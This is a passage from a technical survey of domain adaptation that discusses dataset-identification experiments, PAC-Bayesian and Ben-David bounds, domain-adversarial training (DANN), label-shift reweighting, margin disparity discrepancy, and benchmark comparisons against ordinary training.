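A stronger domain classifier is less likely to underestimate the divergence. For neural networks, however, it usually produces a divergence so high that the bound is vacuous.

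### Networks that name the dataset

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier must tell which collection an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with large modern collections built to be diverse. They trained a network on a million images from each of three of these collections: YFCC (photos from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both images from across the web). On 10,000 new images from each, the network named the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

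The result did not depend on a particular choice of collections or network. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, and accuracy was above 62% every time and above 80% in 16 cases. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the original three. As a control, they divided a single collection at random into artificial "datasets". A network could then fit the training labels only by memorising individual images, which became harder as the number of images grew. The accuracy on real collections therefore comes from differences between them.

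These differences may have little to do with what the images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that the datasets differ in original image resolution, and that resizing every image to a common size leaves traces that a network can detect. Networks could tell datasets apart even when the images were procedurally generated and had no meaningful content. Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped real images by features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. The groups matched the original datasets little better than chance.

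That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because clustering finds the largest differences among images, such as those between animals and buildings, and can miss a smaller but consistent difference between collections. Liu and He found that a linear classifier on features learned without dataset labels could still identify which collection an image came from with 78% accuracy, although those features may also have contained traces of resizing.

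The discrepancy term in the Ben-David bound covers differences in resizing as well as differences in content. If two networks in H could disagree on exactly the images with a certain resizing trace, that trace counts towards the term. A network trained to recognise objects may ignore the trace, but it still counts because the term is a maximum over all pairs of hypotheses in the class.

The same test works on text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied datasets used to train language models. (Youssef Mansour is not the Mansour of the discrepancy distance.) Two of the datasets, C4 and FineWeb, come from the same web archive and were filtered similarly. The table shows how accurately different classifiers told them apart and the lower estimate of the discrepancy term that each accuracy implies.

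| Classifier | Accuracy | Implied discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 160 million parameters, full text | 87.4% | 0.75 |
| Same type of network, text without formatting | 72.4% | 0.45 |
| Word counts only | 63.5% | 0.27 |
| Two machine learning researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

A developer would judge the two datasets fairly similar using word counts but far apart using the network. The contrast was even larger when Mansour and Heckel compared answers that two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote to the same prompts. The 160-million-parameter network was wrong 48.7% of the time, which implies a discrepancy of 0.03. A classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter model was wrong only 30% of the time, which implies a discrepancy of 0.40.

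Mansour and Heckel also measured transfer between datasets. They trained a small language model on each of seven datasets and measured each model's perplexity, a score for how badly it predicts a text, on all seven. On each dataset, the model trained on it had the lowest perplexity, as expected if the differences between datasets matter. But the increase in perplexity from training on a different dataset varied widely. On DolmaCC, the RefinedWeb model had a perplexity of 32.9, only 3% higher than the DolmaCC model's 31.9. On RefinedWeb, the DolmaCC model had a perplexity of 49.8, 42% higher than the RefinedWeb model's 35.1.

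The Ben-David bound does not apply directly to perplexity, but this asymmetry still points to a general weakness of using distance to predict transfer. The discrepancy term and λ stay the same when source and target are swapped, so neither could have been used to predict which direction would work well.

### PAC-Bayesian bounds for networks

An allowance that depends on VC dimension is the same for every network in a class. In PAC-Bayesian bounds, which Germain and colleagues brought to domain adaptation, the allowance can differ between networks. These bounds apply to a probability distribution Q over networks, for example a trained network with random noise added to its weights. The developer chooses a prior P, a distribution over networks that must not depend on the data used to evaluate the sampling term. The allowance depends on KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.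 If training moves the network only a short way from the prior, the allowance can be small even when the network has millions of parameters.

Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, proved the first bounds of this kind for tasks with more than two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

ε_T(Q) ≤ ε̂_S(Q) + E_{h∼Q}[d̂_h] + λ̂ + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln √(4m) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

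where ε_T(Q) is the average target error of networks drawn from Q, ε̂_S(Q) is their average error on the source sample, and m is the number of unlabelled target examples. The term λ̂ is the joint error on the two samples instead of the full distributions. For a network h, d̂_h is the largest difference between the samples in how often h disagrees with any other hypothesis. It never exceeds the sample version of the discrepancy term, which covers all pairs. To estimate it, Sicilia and colleagues train a second network to agree with h on one sample and disagree with it on the other.

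The last term can still be large. Sicilia and colleagues use a KL divergence of 46,000 as an example when describing their training method. With 5,000 target examples, the term would then be about 2.1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 2.3 million examples. That is far fewer than the trillions the VC dimension requires, but more than most adaptation tasks have.

Sicilia and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on handwritten and photographed digits, pictures of objects in different styles, Amazon reviews, and texts labelled by how their sentences relate. They used target labels to study the terms that a developer could not measure. Their upper estimates of λ̂ were mostly close to 0, and most of those above 0.3 came from language tasks. These low values give only limited support to the claim that realistic tasks have a small joint error, because a flexible network can memorise both samples,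 which makes λ̂ small even if λ is large. The upper estimates of λ itself, which used fresh examples and allowed for sampling error, were much more spread out, and many were large.

They also checked whether the estimated divergence predicts the difference between source and target error. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the cases fall in the same order on both quantities and around 0 if the quantities are unrelated.

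| Data | Divergence over all pairs | Divergence for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Relations between sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Pictures of objects | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |

Overall the divergence is informative, and it does better than a statistic designed to detect shift, which reached 0.29. But it is unreliable on individual types of data. The Amazon reviews come from the collection on which Ben-David and colleagues reported a good correlation in 2010. In the larger experiment, which uses every category as a target and includes neural networks as well as linear models, the correlation for the divergence over all pairs disappears.

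On the digits, many estimates were close to the maximum of 1 whatever the actual difference in error, so they could not be used to rank the cases. Some estimates of the divergence over all pairs were close to 0 even though the errors differed noticeably, which Sicilia and colleagues attribute to poor approximation. On the pictures of objects, one group of cases had a divergence near 1 and an error difference of about 0.4, while another had a lower divergence of about 0.8 but a larger error difference of about 0.6.

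Sicilia and colleagues report these terms separately and give no value for the whole bound. Wherever the divergence is close to 1, the total is at least close to 1, whatever the other terms are. Omitting the total is common in the field. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 published adaptation bounds and found that none of the papers had computed a complete one, although some had computed individual terms.

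They then computed four PAC-Bayesian bounds for neural networks on two tasks with deliberately favourable conditions, and all four were vacuous at first. One task used plain handwritten digits and digits blended with photographs, mixed in different proportions in the source and target. The other used chest X-rays from two collections, with a fifth of the target collection added to the source. In both tasks, the source and target had the same labelling rule, the source covered every kind of target input, and no input was more than about 11 times as likely in the target as in the source.

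The bounds improved when Breitholtz and Johansson used some of the source data to choose the prior. They trained a network briefly on, for instance, 30% of the source examples and centred the prior on its weights. They then continued training on all the source data and evaluated the bound on the remaining 70%. Training now moved the network only a short distance from the prior, and some of the bounds fell below 1. The lowest was a bound by Germain and colleagues, but it includes a term that requires target labels. Among those that do not, the best was a bound based on reweighting:

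ε_T(Q) ≤ (1/γ) · ε̂_w(Q) + β · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

Here ε̂_w(Q) is the source error after weighting each example by p_T(x)/p_S(x), β is the largest such weight, m is the number of source examples used to evaluate the bound, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The factor β multiplies the allowance, so with β = 11 the developer needs 11 times as many examples as without a shift.

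Even these tighter bounds were of limited practical use. They apply to the average over randomly drawn networks, not to one particular network. They also did not show when to stop training, because the lowest bound and the lowest target error occurred at different points in training.

The reweighting bound replaces the divergence and λ with two assumptions, that only covariate shift occurs and that the source fully covers the target. Breitholtz and Johansson also assumed that the weights were known exactly, which was reasonable because they had mixed the data themselves. A developer would have to estimate the weights, and Ben-David and Urner proved that this can require an impractical amount of data. The coverage assumption also fails on many standard benchmarks. Breitholtz and Johansson give the example of training on photographs of house numbers and testing on handwritten digits, which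 look too different for the source to cover the target.

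## Experiments on networks trained to hide the domain

The first two terms of the Ben-David bound can guide training even when their sum is too large to guarantee anything. Two groups turned these terms into a training objective for neural networks. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, and Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify source examples with features that are useless for telling source from target. The two groups then described a joint method, DANN, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015).

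### One training step

A DANN has three parts. The feature extractor turns an input x into features z. The label head predicts the class from z, and the domain head predicts from the same z whether x came from the source or the target. The training objective is

E = L_label − c · (L_dom,S + L_dom,T)

where L_label is the label head's average loss on labelled source examples, and L_dom,S and L_dom,T are the domain head's average losses on source and target inputs. The number c sets how strongly training penalises features that reveal the domain. (The papers write λ for c, but it has nothing to do with the joint error.) Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label head to lower E. It adjusts the domain head to raise E, which means lowering the domain head's own loss.

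In the image experiments of Ganin and colleagues, one step works as follows:

1. The feature extractor computes features for 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images.
2. The label head classifies the source images, and the domain head guesses the domain of all 128.
3. Gradient descent adjusts each head to reduce its own loss.
4. The same step adjusts the feature extractor's weights θ_f to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss L_dom = L_dom,S + L_dom,T:

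θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_label/∂θ_f − c · ∂L_dom/∂θ_f)

Here μ is the step size. The minus sign before c is the only difference from ordinary training. Ganin and Lempitsky implemented it with a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain head. This layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradients passing backward by −c.

Suppose a target image has a single feature z = 1, and the domain head computes the probability of "target" as 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), which is 0.88. A larger z would make the image easier to recognise as a target image. If training could adjust z directly, ordinary gradient descent on the domain loss would increase it by 0.24μ. Gradient reversal would reduce it by 0.24cμ, towards 0, where the domain head gives each domain a probability of 0.5.

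The domain head is unreliable early in training, so Ganin and colleagues increased c gradually, from 0 at the start to 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

### What the objective leaves out

The label loss is a proxy for the source error, and the domain head's loss is a proxy for the divergence, through the identity d̂_H = 2(1 − 2·err), where err is the domain head's error. λ has no proxy because it depends on target labels, yet it changes as each training step changes the features. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, describe this as a gap between theory and algorithm. They assume that λ stays small, but note that it is unclear how much learned features increase it in practice.

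The domain head also estimates the wrong divergence. Ajakan et al. and Ganin et al. both justify their method with the 2006 theorem, which uses d_H, but the corrected bound needs d_HΔH.

In the earlier spam example, the features "asks for money" and "comes from a stranger" always agree in the source and always differ in the target. Suppose the domain head is a logistic regression on these two features, the type that Ajakan and colleagues used. Its loss is lowest when it ignores both features and gives every message a 50% chance of coming from the target. It then sends no gradient back to the feature extractor, so the domain loss doesn't change the features. But a label head that relies on the sender has no source error and is wrong on every target message.

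Ganin and Lempitsky did use the corrected bound. They point out that the best domain classifier gives an upper limit on d_HΔH if its class contains every disagreement between two label heads. To ensure this, they suggest building the domain head from two copies of the label head, with a small network on top that detects when the copies disagree. In the 2015 image experiments, Ganin and colleagues instead used ordinary fully connected layers and called the choice arbitrary. Such a head may be able to represent many disagreements, but because it takes one gradient step at a time while the features keep changing, it may be far from the best domain classifier. The divergence estimated from its error is then too low.

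### The original results

Ajakan and colleagues tested DANN on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, which gave twelve source-target pairs. Each network had one hidden layer and received 2,000 labelled source reviews, and DANN also received 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. The researchers repeated the test on features from a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns without labels to restore inputs with random parts erased. Ganin and colleagues later reran both tests, choosing the settings differently. The table gives target error rates averaged over the twelve pairs.

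| Study and input | Standard network | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, word counts | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| 2014, autoencoder features | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| 2015, word counts | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| 2015, autoencoder features | 19.7% | 18.7% |

Hiding the domain reduced the error by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, while the autoencoder features reduced it by more than 4 points. Both papers report that a linear domain classifier found a larger distance between the domains on the autoencoder features than on the original word counts, and both remark that a larger distance with a lower error seems to contradict the theory. The result is consistent with the bound, because the bound is only an upper limit and includes λ, which the autoencoder features may have reduced. Still, the representation with the larger divergence clearly transferred better. Part of the larger distance may come from the size of the representation,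 which has 30,000 numbers per review instead of 5,000 and includes the original word counts.

The gains are so small that it matters how the settings were chosen. In 2014 Ajakan and colleagues chose c and the size of the hidden layer using 100 labelled target reviews, which a developer in the unsupervised setting would not have. In 2015 Ganin and colleagues used "reverse validation", which needs no target labels. They trained a classifier on the source data and used it to label the target data, then trained a second classifier on those labels and tested it on held-out source examples.

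Reverse validation can fail to detect a useless classifier. In the example of two intervals mapped onto one, the first classifier would label every target input incorrectly. A second classifier trained on those labels with the same features would learn the same cut-off at 1/2 and make no mistakes on the source. The reverse validation error would then be 0, although the target error is 1.

DANN helped more on images. Ganin and colleagues trained a network on about 500,000 synthetic images of numbers and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. DANN closed almost 80% of the gap in accuracy between a network trained only on the synthetic images and one trained on labelled SVHN images.

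But adaptation from MNIST to SVHN did not work, and Ganin and Lempitsky call this pair "a failure example". The failure alone does not show which term of the bound was responsible. The features of the two domains may have remained distinguishable, or training may have aligned SVHN digits with the wrong MNIST digits. Training a fresh domain classifier on the final features would help to separate these explanations. Training a new label head on those features with target labels would also help, and Johansson and colleagues did this in their experiments with missing digits.

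### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues tracked accuracy while training DANN on four source-target pairs drawn from MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a collection of digits from US mail. They reduced all images to 16 × 16 greyscale pixels and used a small network with two convolutional layers. In all four cases, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

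They concluded that training the feature extractor and domain head for too long can hurt when class proportions differ, and described the curves as consistent with their lower bound. The curves are consistent with it, but the bound limits what an aligned representation can achieve and does not predict a peak followed by a decline. The experiment also leaves other explanations open:

- **Ordinary overfitting:** the network may have become too specialised to the source images. Zhao and colleagues show accuracy without adaptation as a single horizontal line, so the plots do not reveal whether an ordinary network would also have peaked and declined.
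- **Mismatched classes:** alignment can match the features of one digit with those of another even when the class proportions are equal, as in the interval example.
- **Unstable training:** the feature extractor and domain head have opposing goals, and a poor balance between them could damage the features whatever the class proportions.

A second set of experiments comes closer to isolating label shift. Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, the source, and used all of USPS as the target. In another test they kept only zeros and ones in both collections and removed 70% of the source zeros. If the digits were equally common before the removal, the source and target class proportions in both tests differ by a total variation of about 0.27. A network with perfectly aligned features and no source error must then be wrong on at least about 27% of the target.

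The decline was stronger in these tests, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the larger label shift. These tests are better evidence than the original four curves, especially as each new curve averages five runs. But the researchers had also switched to more powerful networks, and removing digits left less source data. They report no control run with balanced classes.

### Changing the proportions and correcting for them

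Tachet des Combes and colleagues provided a cleaner test by changing the training objective to allow for label shift. They weighted the source features by the class weights w_y described earlier, the ratios of target to source class proportions, and had the domain head compare the result with the target features. The network therefore no longer had to make the class proportions match. They also weighted the label loss so that every class counted equally, whatever its share of the source data.

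The weights depend on the target's class proportions, which the method estimates from the label head's predictions. Let C_ij be the share of source examples that belong to class j and that the label head assigns to class i, and let μ_i be the share of target examples that it assigns to class i. If the label head makes the same kinds of mistakes within each class in both domains, then

Σ_j C_ij · w_j = μ_i for every class i

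Take the earlier example in which a classifier is wrong on 4% of positives and 10% of negatives, and positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. The classifier labels 87.4% of the target as positive. The two equations are

0.48·w₁ + 0.05·w₀ = 0.874

0.02·w₁ + 0.45·w₀ = 0.126

and their solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, the correct weights. Simply counting the predictions would have given a positive rate of 87.4% instead of 90%. In practice, Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for non-negative weights that come as close as possible to solving the equations. They update the weights after each pass through the data, averaging the new estimate with the old one.

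The experiments tested the method on standard image collections and on altered versions that kept only 30% of the source examples from the first half of the classes. VisDA contains computer renderings and real images of objects, and Office-Home contains objects in four visual styles. The table gives target accuracy.

| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted, estimated weights | Reweighted, true weights |
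|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, altered | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, altered | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Altering the class proportions hardly changed the accuracy of the unadapted network on the digits and VisDA, but it removed much of DANN's benefit. On VisDA, DANN's gain fell from 13.5 points to 3.8. Reweighting recovered most of the lost benefit. DANN still beat no adaptation in every comparison with altered proportions, by between 0.5 and 7.5 points. This contradicts the claim by Zhao and colleagues that alignment under a large label shift will only increase the target error.

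That comparison favors DANN, because each score is the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. A developer without target labels could not identify that point. On the altered digits, DANN's accuracy peaked after a few passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy with reweighting kept improving. The best scores do not show this decline and probably understate the benefit of reweighting.

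DANN's average error on the altered digits was 16.8%, well below the minimum of roughly 27% for a network with perfectly aligned features and no source error. At their best, these networks must therefore have had features that still differed between the domains, made some mistakes on the source, or both.

Reweighting only the label loss with the true weights raised accuracy on the altered digits from 83.2% to 84.5%, while reweighting only the domain loss raised it to 94.4%, almost the same as reweighting both. The networks and data were the same, so the pressure to match unequal class proportions caused most of DANN's drop in accuracy on this task. Together with the accuracy gains from reweighting, this is good evidence that label shift explains the decline when class proportions differ greatly.

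This evidence is weaker for the four original curves. Tachet des Combes and colleagues say the classes in their unaltered datasets, including MNIST and USPS, are fairly balanced. Reweighting the domain loss with the true weights still raised accuracy on the unaltered digits by 2.2 points, so the small natural imbalance matters somewhat. Their main experiments did not include SVHN.

The researchers also generated 100 tasks with random subsets of the digit classes in the source or the target. Reweighting with estimated weights beat DANN on all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and the gain tended to be larger when the class proportions differed more.

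The method depends on generalised label shift. If the features of a class differ between the domains, the label head's mistakes change and the estimated weights can be wrong. The domain head then pushes the features towards the wrong class proportions. Every target class must also occur in the source, or its weight is undefined. In the table, replacing the estimated weights with the true ones adds 0.4 to 3.3 points, which shows roughly how much is lost by estimating them.

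### A second classifier in place of the domain head

Other researchers tried to make the training objective match the theorem more closely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, start from the fact that the discrepancy term covers all pairs of hypotheses, while the developer will use only one classifier h. They define the disparity discrepancy of h as

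d_h = sup_{h′∈H} [ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)]

where ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) are again rates of disagreement. The proof of the Ben-David bound compares the domains only on disagreements between h and the ideal joint hypothesis h*. Since h* is one of the candidates for h′, it follows that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_h + λ

This is never looser than the Ben-David bound, but it may be no tighter. In the earlier cut-off example, the learned rule, with its cut-off at 0.7, and a rule with its cut-off at 1.5 disagree on 80% of target inputs and 30% of source inputs. The difference is 0.5, the same as the original discrepancy term.

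As in the PAC-Bayesian experiments, a developer can estimate d_h by replacing the domain head with a second classifier, or critic, trained to agree with h on source data and disagree with it on target data. The feature extractor receives the reversed gradient and learns features on which the critic cannot do both. Unlike an ordinary domain head, the critic directly measures disagreements between label classifiers, as the theorem requires.

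Zhang and colleagues extend the definition to several classes and to classifiers that output scores. A classifier's margin on an example is half the difference between its score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. Their loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly as the margin grows, and is 0 once the margin reaches ρ. Using this loss in place of the disagreement rate gives the margin disparity discrepancy, or MDD. A larger ρ reduces the bound's allowance for finite samples but makes the source loss and the discrepancy harder to reduce.

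The table compares target accuracy for networks built on ResNet-50. Office-31 contains 4,652 images of objects, collected from an online shop, a webcam and a digital camera. CDAN is a version of DANN whose domain head also receives the label head's predictions.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.1% | 46.1% | – |
| DANN | 82.2% | 57.6% | – |
| CDAN | 87.7% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
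| MDD | 88.9% | 68.1% | 74.6% |

These were the best results in the paper's comparison in 2019, though they are now mainly of historical interest. MDD beats DANN by 6.7 points on Office-31 and 10.5 on Office-Home. Being closer to the theorem may not explain much of this gain, because CDAN achieves most of it with a domain head. The margin itself contributed a little. Accuracy on Office-31 rose from 87.6% at the lowest margin setting to 88.9%, then fell slightly at higher settings.

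The algorithm also departs from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the margin loss, whose gradients vanish during training, with smoother losses. They also treat λ as a constant. That is correct for fixed features, but their algorithm trains the feature extractor too, so λ can rise unnoticed, as it can with DANN.

Fixing one classifier does not solve the problem of a hypothesis class that is too large either. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that both the HΔH-divergence and the disparity discrepancy then become meaningless, as is common with deep networks. Zhang and colleagues observed this on one Office-31 pair when they trained the critic without also training the features to oppose it. The estimated discrepancy soon reached its maximum of 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Adversarial training then lowered the estimate, and the settings with a lower final discrepancy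 also had higher target accuracy on this pair.

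## Comparisons of adaptation methods across many datasets

To find out whether methods that reduce the discrepancy generally beat ordinary training, researchers need to compare them on many datasets, not just one pair of Office-31 domains. They also need to use the same networks and tuning effort for every method, and to include a strong baseline. The usual baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which trains only on the labelled source data.

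### Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses, such as the weight c on DANN's domain loss or when to stop training. In ordinary learning, developers try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out labelled data, but in unsupervised adaptation there are no target labels to hold out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete.

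In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested several rules for choosing settings without target labels, using 51 source-target pairs from eight real datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals. They chose settings on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another, then calculated how strongly each rule's score correlated with true target accuracy.

| Rule | Correlation with target accuracy |
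|---|---|
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Source accuracy, reweighted to resemble the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal, which checks predictions on mixtures of target examples | 0.34 |
| Three other rules, including the model's confidence on target inputs | 0.06 or less |

Circular validation, which is close to the reverse validation that Ganin and colleagues used, did best. But a model that scored near 1 could have a true accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%. Some methods lost up to 10 points of accuracy when Lalou and colleagues used the best of these rules instead of target labels. Even this comparison slightly favours adaptation, because they picked the rule for each method by its average target accuracy on the same real datasets.

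Recent work addresses this problem but has not solved it. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for networks that approximate physical simulations, cites several studies in which hyperparameters often mattered more than the choice of method, and argues for evaluating methods and selection rules together. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset for predicting how much individual people will like an image, includes a protocol that uses no target labels. For DANN, the protocol picks a training schedule that keeps the domain head's accuracy near 50% and requires that adaptation not substantially harm learning on the source. These checks correspond to the first two terms of the Ben-David bound. The map that sends two intervals onto one would pass both checks and still have a target error of 1.

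### Alignment against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied domain generalisation, in which the developer has labelled data from several sources but no target data. Their testbed, DomainBed, covered nine methods and seven image datasets. They tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters for each method and target, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average target accuracy under three selection rules. The CORAL method penalises differences in the means and covariances of the features.

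| Data used to choose hyperparameters | ERM | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| One whole training domain at a time | 63.8% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| Labelled target examples | 68.9% | 68.2% | 69.1% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any rule. The choice of rule made a larger difference, though most of the drop in ERM's accuracy in the second row comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits. ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They attribute this to a larger network, data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images) and careful tuning.

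DomainBed is only indirect evidence about the Ben-David bound. Without target data, DANN can only align the sources with one another, as Sicilia and colleagues point out in their work on domain generalisation. For sources P₁ to P_k and a target T, they prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ Σ φ_i ε_i(h) + ½ max_{i,j} d_HΔH(P_i, P_j) + ½ min_{Q∈O} d_HΔH(Q, T) + Σ φ_i λ_i

Here ε_i is the error on source i, λ_i is the joint error for source i and the target, and the weights φ_i add up to 1. The set O contains distributions, such as mixtures of the sources, whose weighted average distance from the sources is no greater than the largest distance between two sources. Aligning the sources reduces the second term, but the target may still be far from every distribution in O.

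In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets that reflect practical problems, such as recognising tumours in tissue from a new hospital. They chose hyperparameters on labelled data from additional domains that were neither source nor target. A developer could do the same only after labelling data from several domains. The table shows results for the six datasets on which they tested alignment methods. Higher scores are better throughout, and SwAV is a form of pre-training explained below.

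| Dataset and measure | ERM | DANN | CORAL | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, accuracy | 82.0 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 |
| Wealth from satellite images, correlation | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Activity of molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 | 26.6 | – |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | – |
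| Animals in camera-trap photos, F1 score | 32.2 | 31.9 | 27.9 | 29.0 |

Neither alignment method beat ERM on any of the six datasets, although several of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. For the camera traps, the unlabelled photos came from cameras other than the target ones. On the wealth task, DANN also did worse than ERM on new data from the training distribution, with a correlation of 0.50 instead of 0.66, so part of its failure there was a higher source error, which a developer could have noticed. Faulty code is unlikely to explain these results, because all the methods except CORAL beat ERM when Sagawa and colleagues ran them on a standard benchmark, adapting from photos to sketches.

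Gains on standard benchmarks can also shrink under a stricter protocol. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, MDD beat an unadapted network by 12.8 points on Office-31 and 22.0 points on Office-Home. In Lalou and colleagues' comparison, it gained 1 point on Office-31 and lost 2 on Office-Home. About half of the change on Office-Home came from a better baseline, since their unadapted network reached 58% instead of 46.1%. The data splits also differed, and Lalou and colleagues used only one split for neural networks, so small differences mean little. In the same comparison, DANN gained 5 points on digits, 2 on Office-31 and 1 on Office-Home. Lalou and colleagues write that DANN improved on every dataset, but their table shows a fall from 54% to 41% on brain signals.

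### Changing the class proportions

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, tested whether label shift also harms adaptation methods other than adversarial training. They took 56 source-target pairs from 14 image, text and tabular datasets, and resampled the target data to change its class proportions by varying amounts. This produced 560 pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

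The learning rate and one other general setting were tuned for the unadapted model on held-out source data, and every method then used the same values. Settings specific to a method followed the recommendations in its original paper. Source accuracy also determined when to stop training. Using target accuracy instead changed the results by about 2 points on image datasets and 8 points on tabular datasets.

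Adaptation often helped when class proportions stayed the same or changed little. Under the most severe changes, every method except Noisy Student did worse on average than the unadapted model. Noisy Student is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on target data. Other self-training also did worse than the unadapted model, so the failures were not specific to methods that align features.

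Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method:

1. Before each pass through the data, resample the source so that all classes are equally common. Do the same for the target, using the model's current predictions as labels.
2. After training, estimate the target's class proportions p̂_j and adjust the probability f_j that the model gives to each class j: f′_j = p̂_j f_j / Σ_k p̂_k f_k

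For example, if a model gives an input a 40% probability of being positive, and 90% of the target examples are positive, the adjusted probability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%.

These corrections often added 2 to 10 points when class proportions changed greatly, and made less than half a point of difference when they did not change. They also did better than the reweighted DANN of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which improved on ordinary DANN but often did worse than the unadapted model under severe shifts. Reweighted DANN had done better in the original experiments, where the researchers reported the best test accuracy reached at any point in training.

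No corrected method was best on every type of data. A self-training method did best on images, a version of DANN did best on tables, and an unadapted model with only the second correction did best on text.

Lalou and colleagues found the same weakness in optimal transport, a method that moves source inputs so that their distribution matches the target's, without training a neural network. On simulated data with a conditional shift, it raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, as high as training on target labels. With a label shift, it lowered accuracy from 85% to 60%. On real data, it gained 24 points on newsgroup posts and lost 8 on Amazon reviews, where class proportions differ. A developer who does not know the type of shift therefore cannot predict whether the method will raise or lower accuracy.

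### Features that transfer but stay separable

SwAV, which did well on the tumour images, is a form of contrastive pre-training and does not try to align the domains. The developer makes randomly altered copies of unlabelled images, by cropping or recolouring them, and trains a network to give similar features to copies of the same image and different features to copies of different images. The developer then trains the network further on labelled source data.

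In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pre-trained networks this way on images from both domains. For the last pair in the table, they used an existing network pre-trained on images from the target collection. DomainNet contains objects in four visual styles. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the source and target contain different kinds of objects from the same broad classes. The table gives target accuracy, and every method used the same strong image alterations.

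| Dataset | ERM | DANN | Contrastive pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

Shen and colleagues measured how separable the domains were by training classifiers to distinguish between domains within a single class, such as clock photos from clock sketches. On DomainNet, these classifiers were wrong 8% of the time with the pre-trained features and 14% with DANN's. Pre-training nearly matched DANN's target accuracy even though its features made the domains easier to tell apart.

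Their explanation depends on which kinds of image the random alterations connect. Consider four inputs: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. The sketches are the source. Suppose an alteration has these effects:

- **Nothing changes:** 60% of the time, the class and the domain both stay the same.
- **Only the domain changes:** 20% of the time, for instance when a clock photo loses its colour and looks like a clock sketch.
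- **Only the class changes:** 15% of the time, for instance when a tight crop removes what distinguishes a clock from a butterfly.
- **Both change:** 5% of the time.

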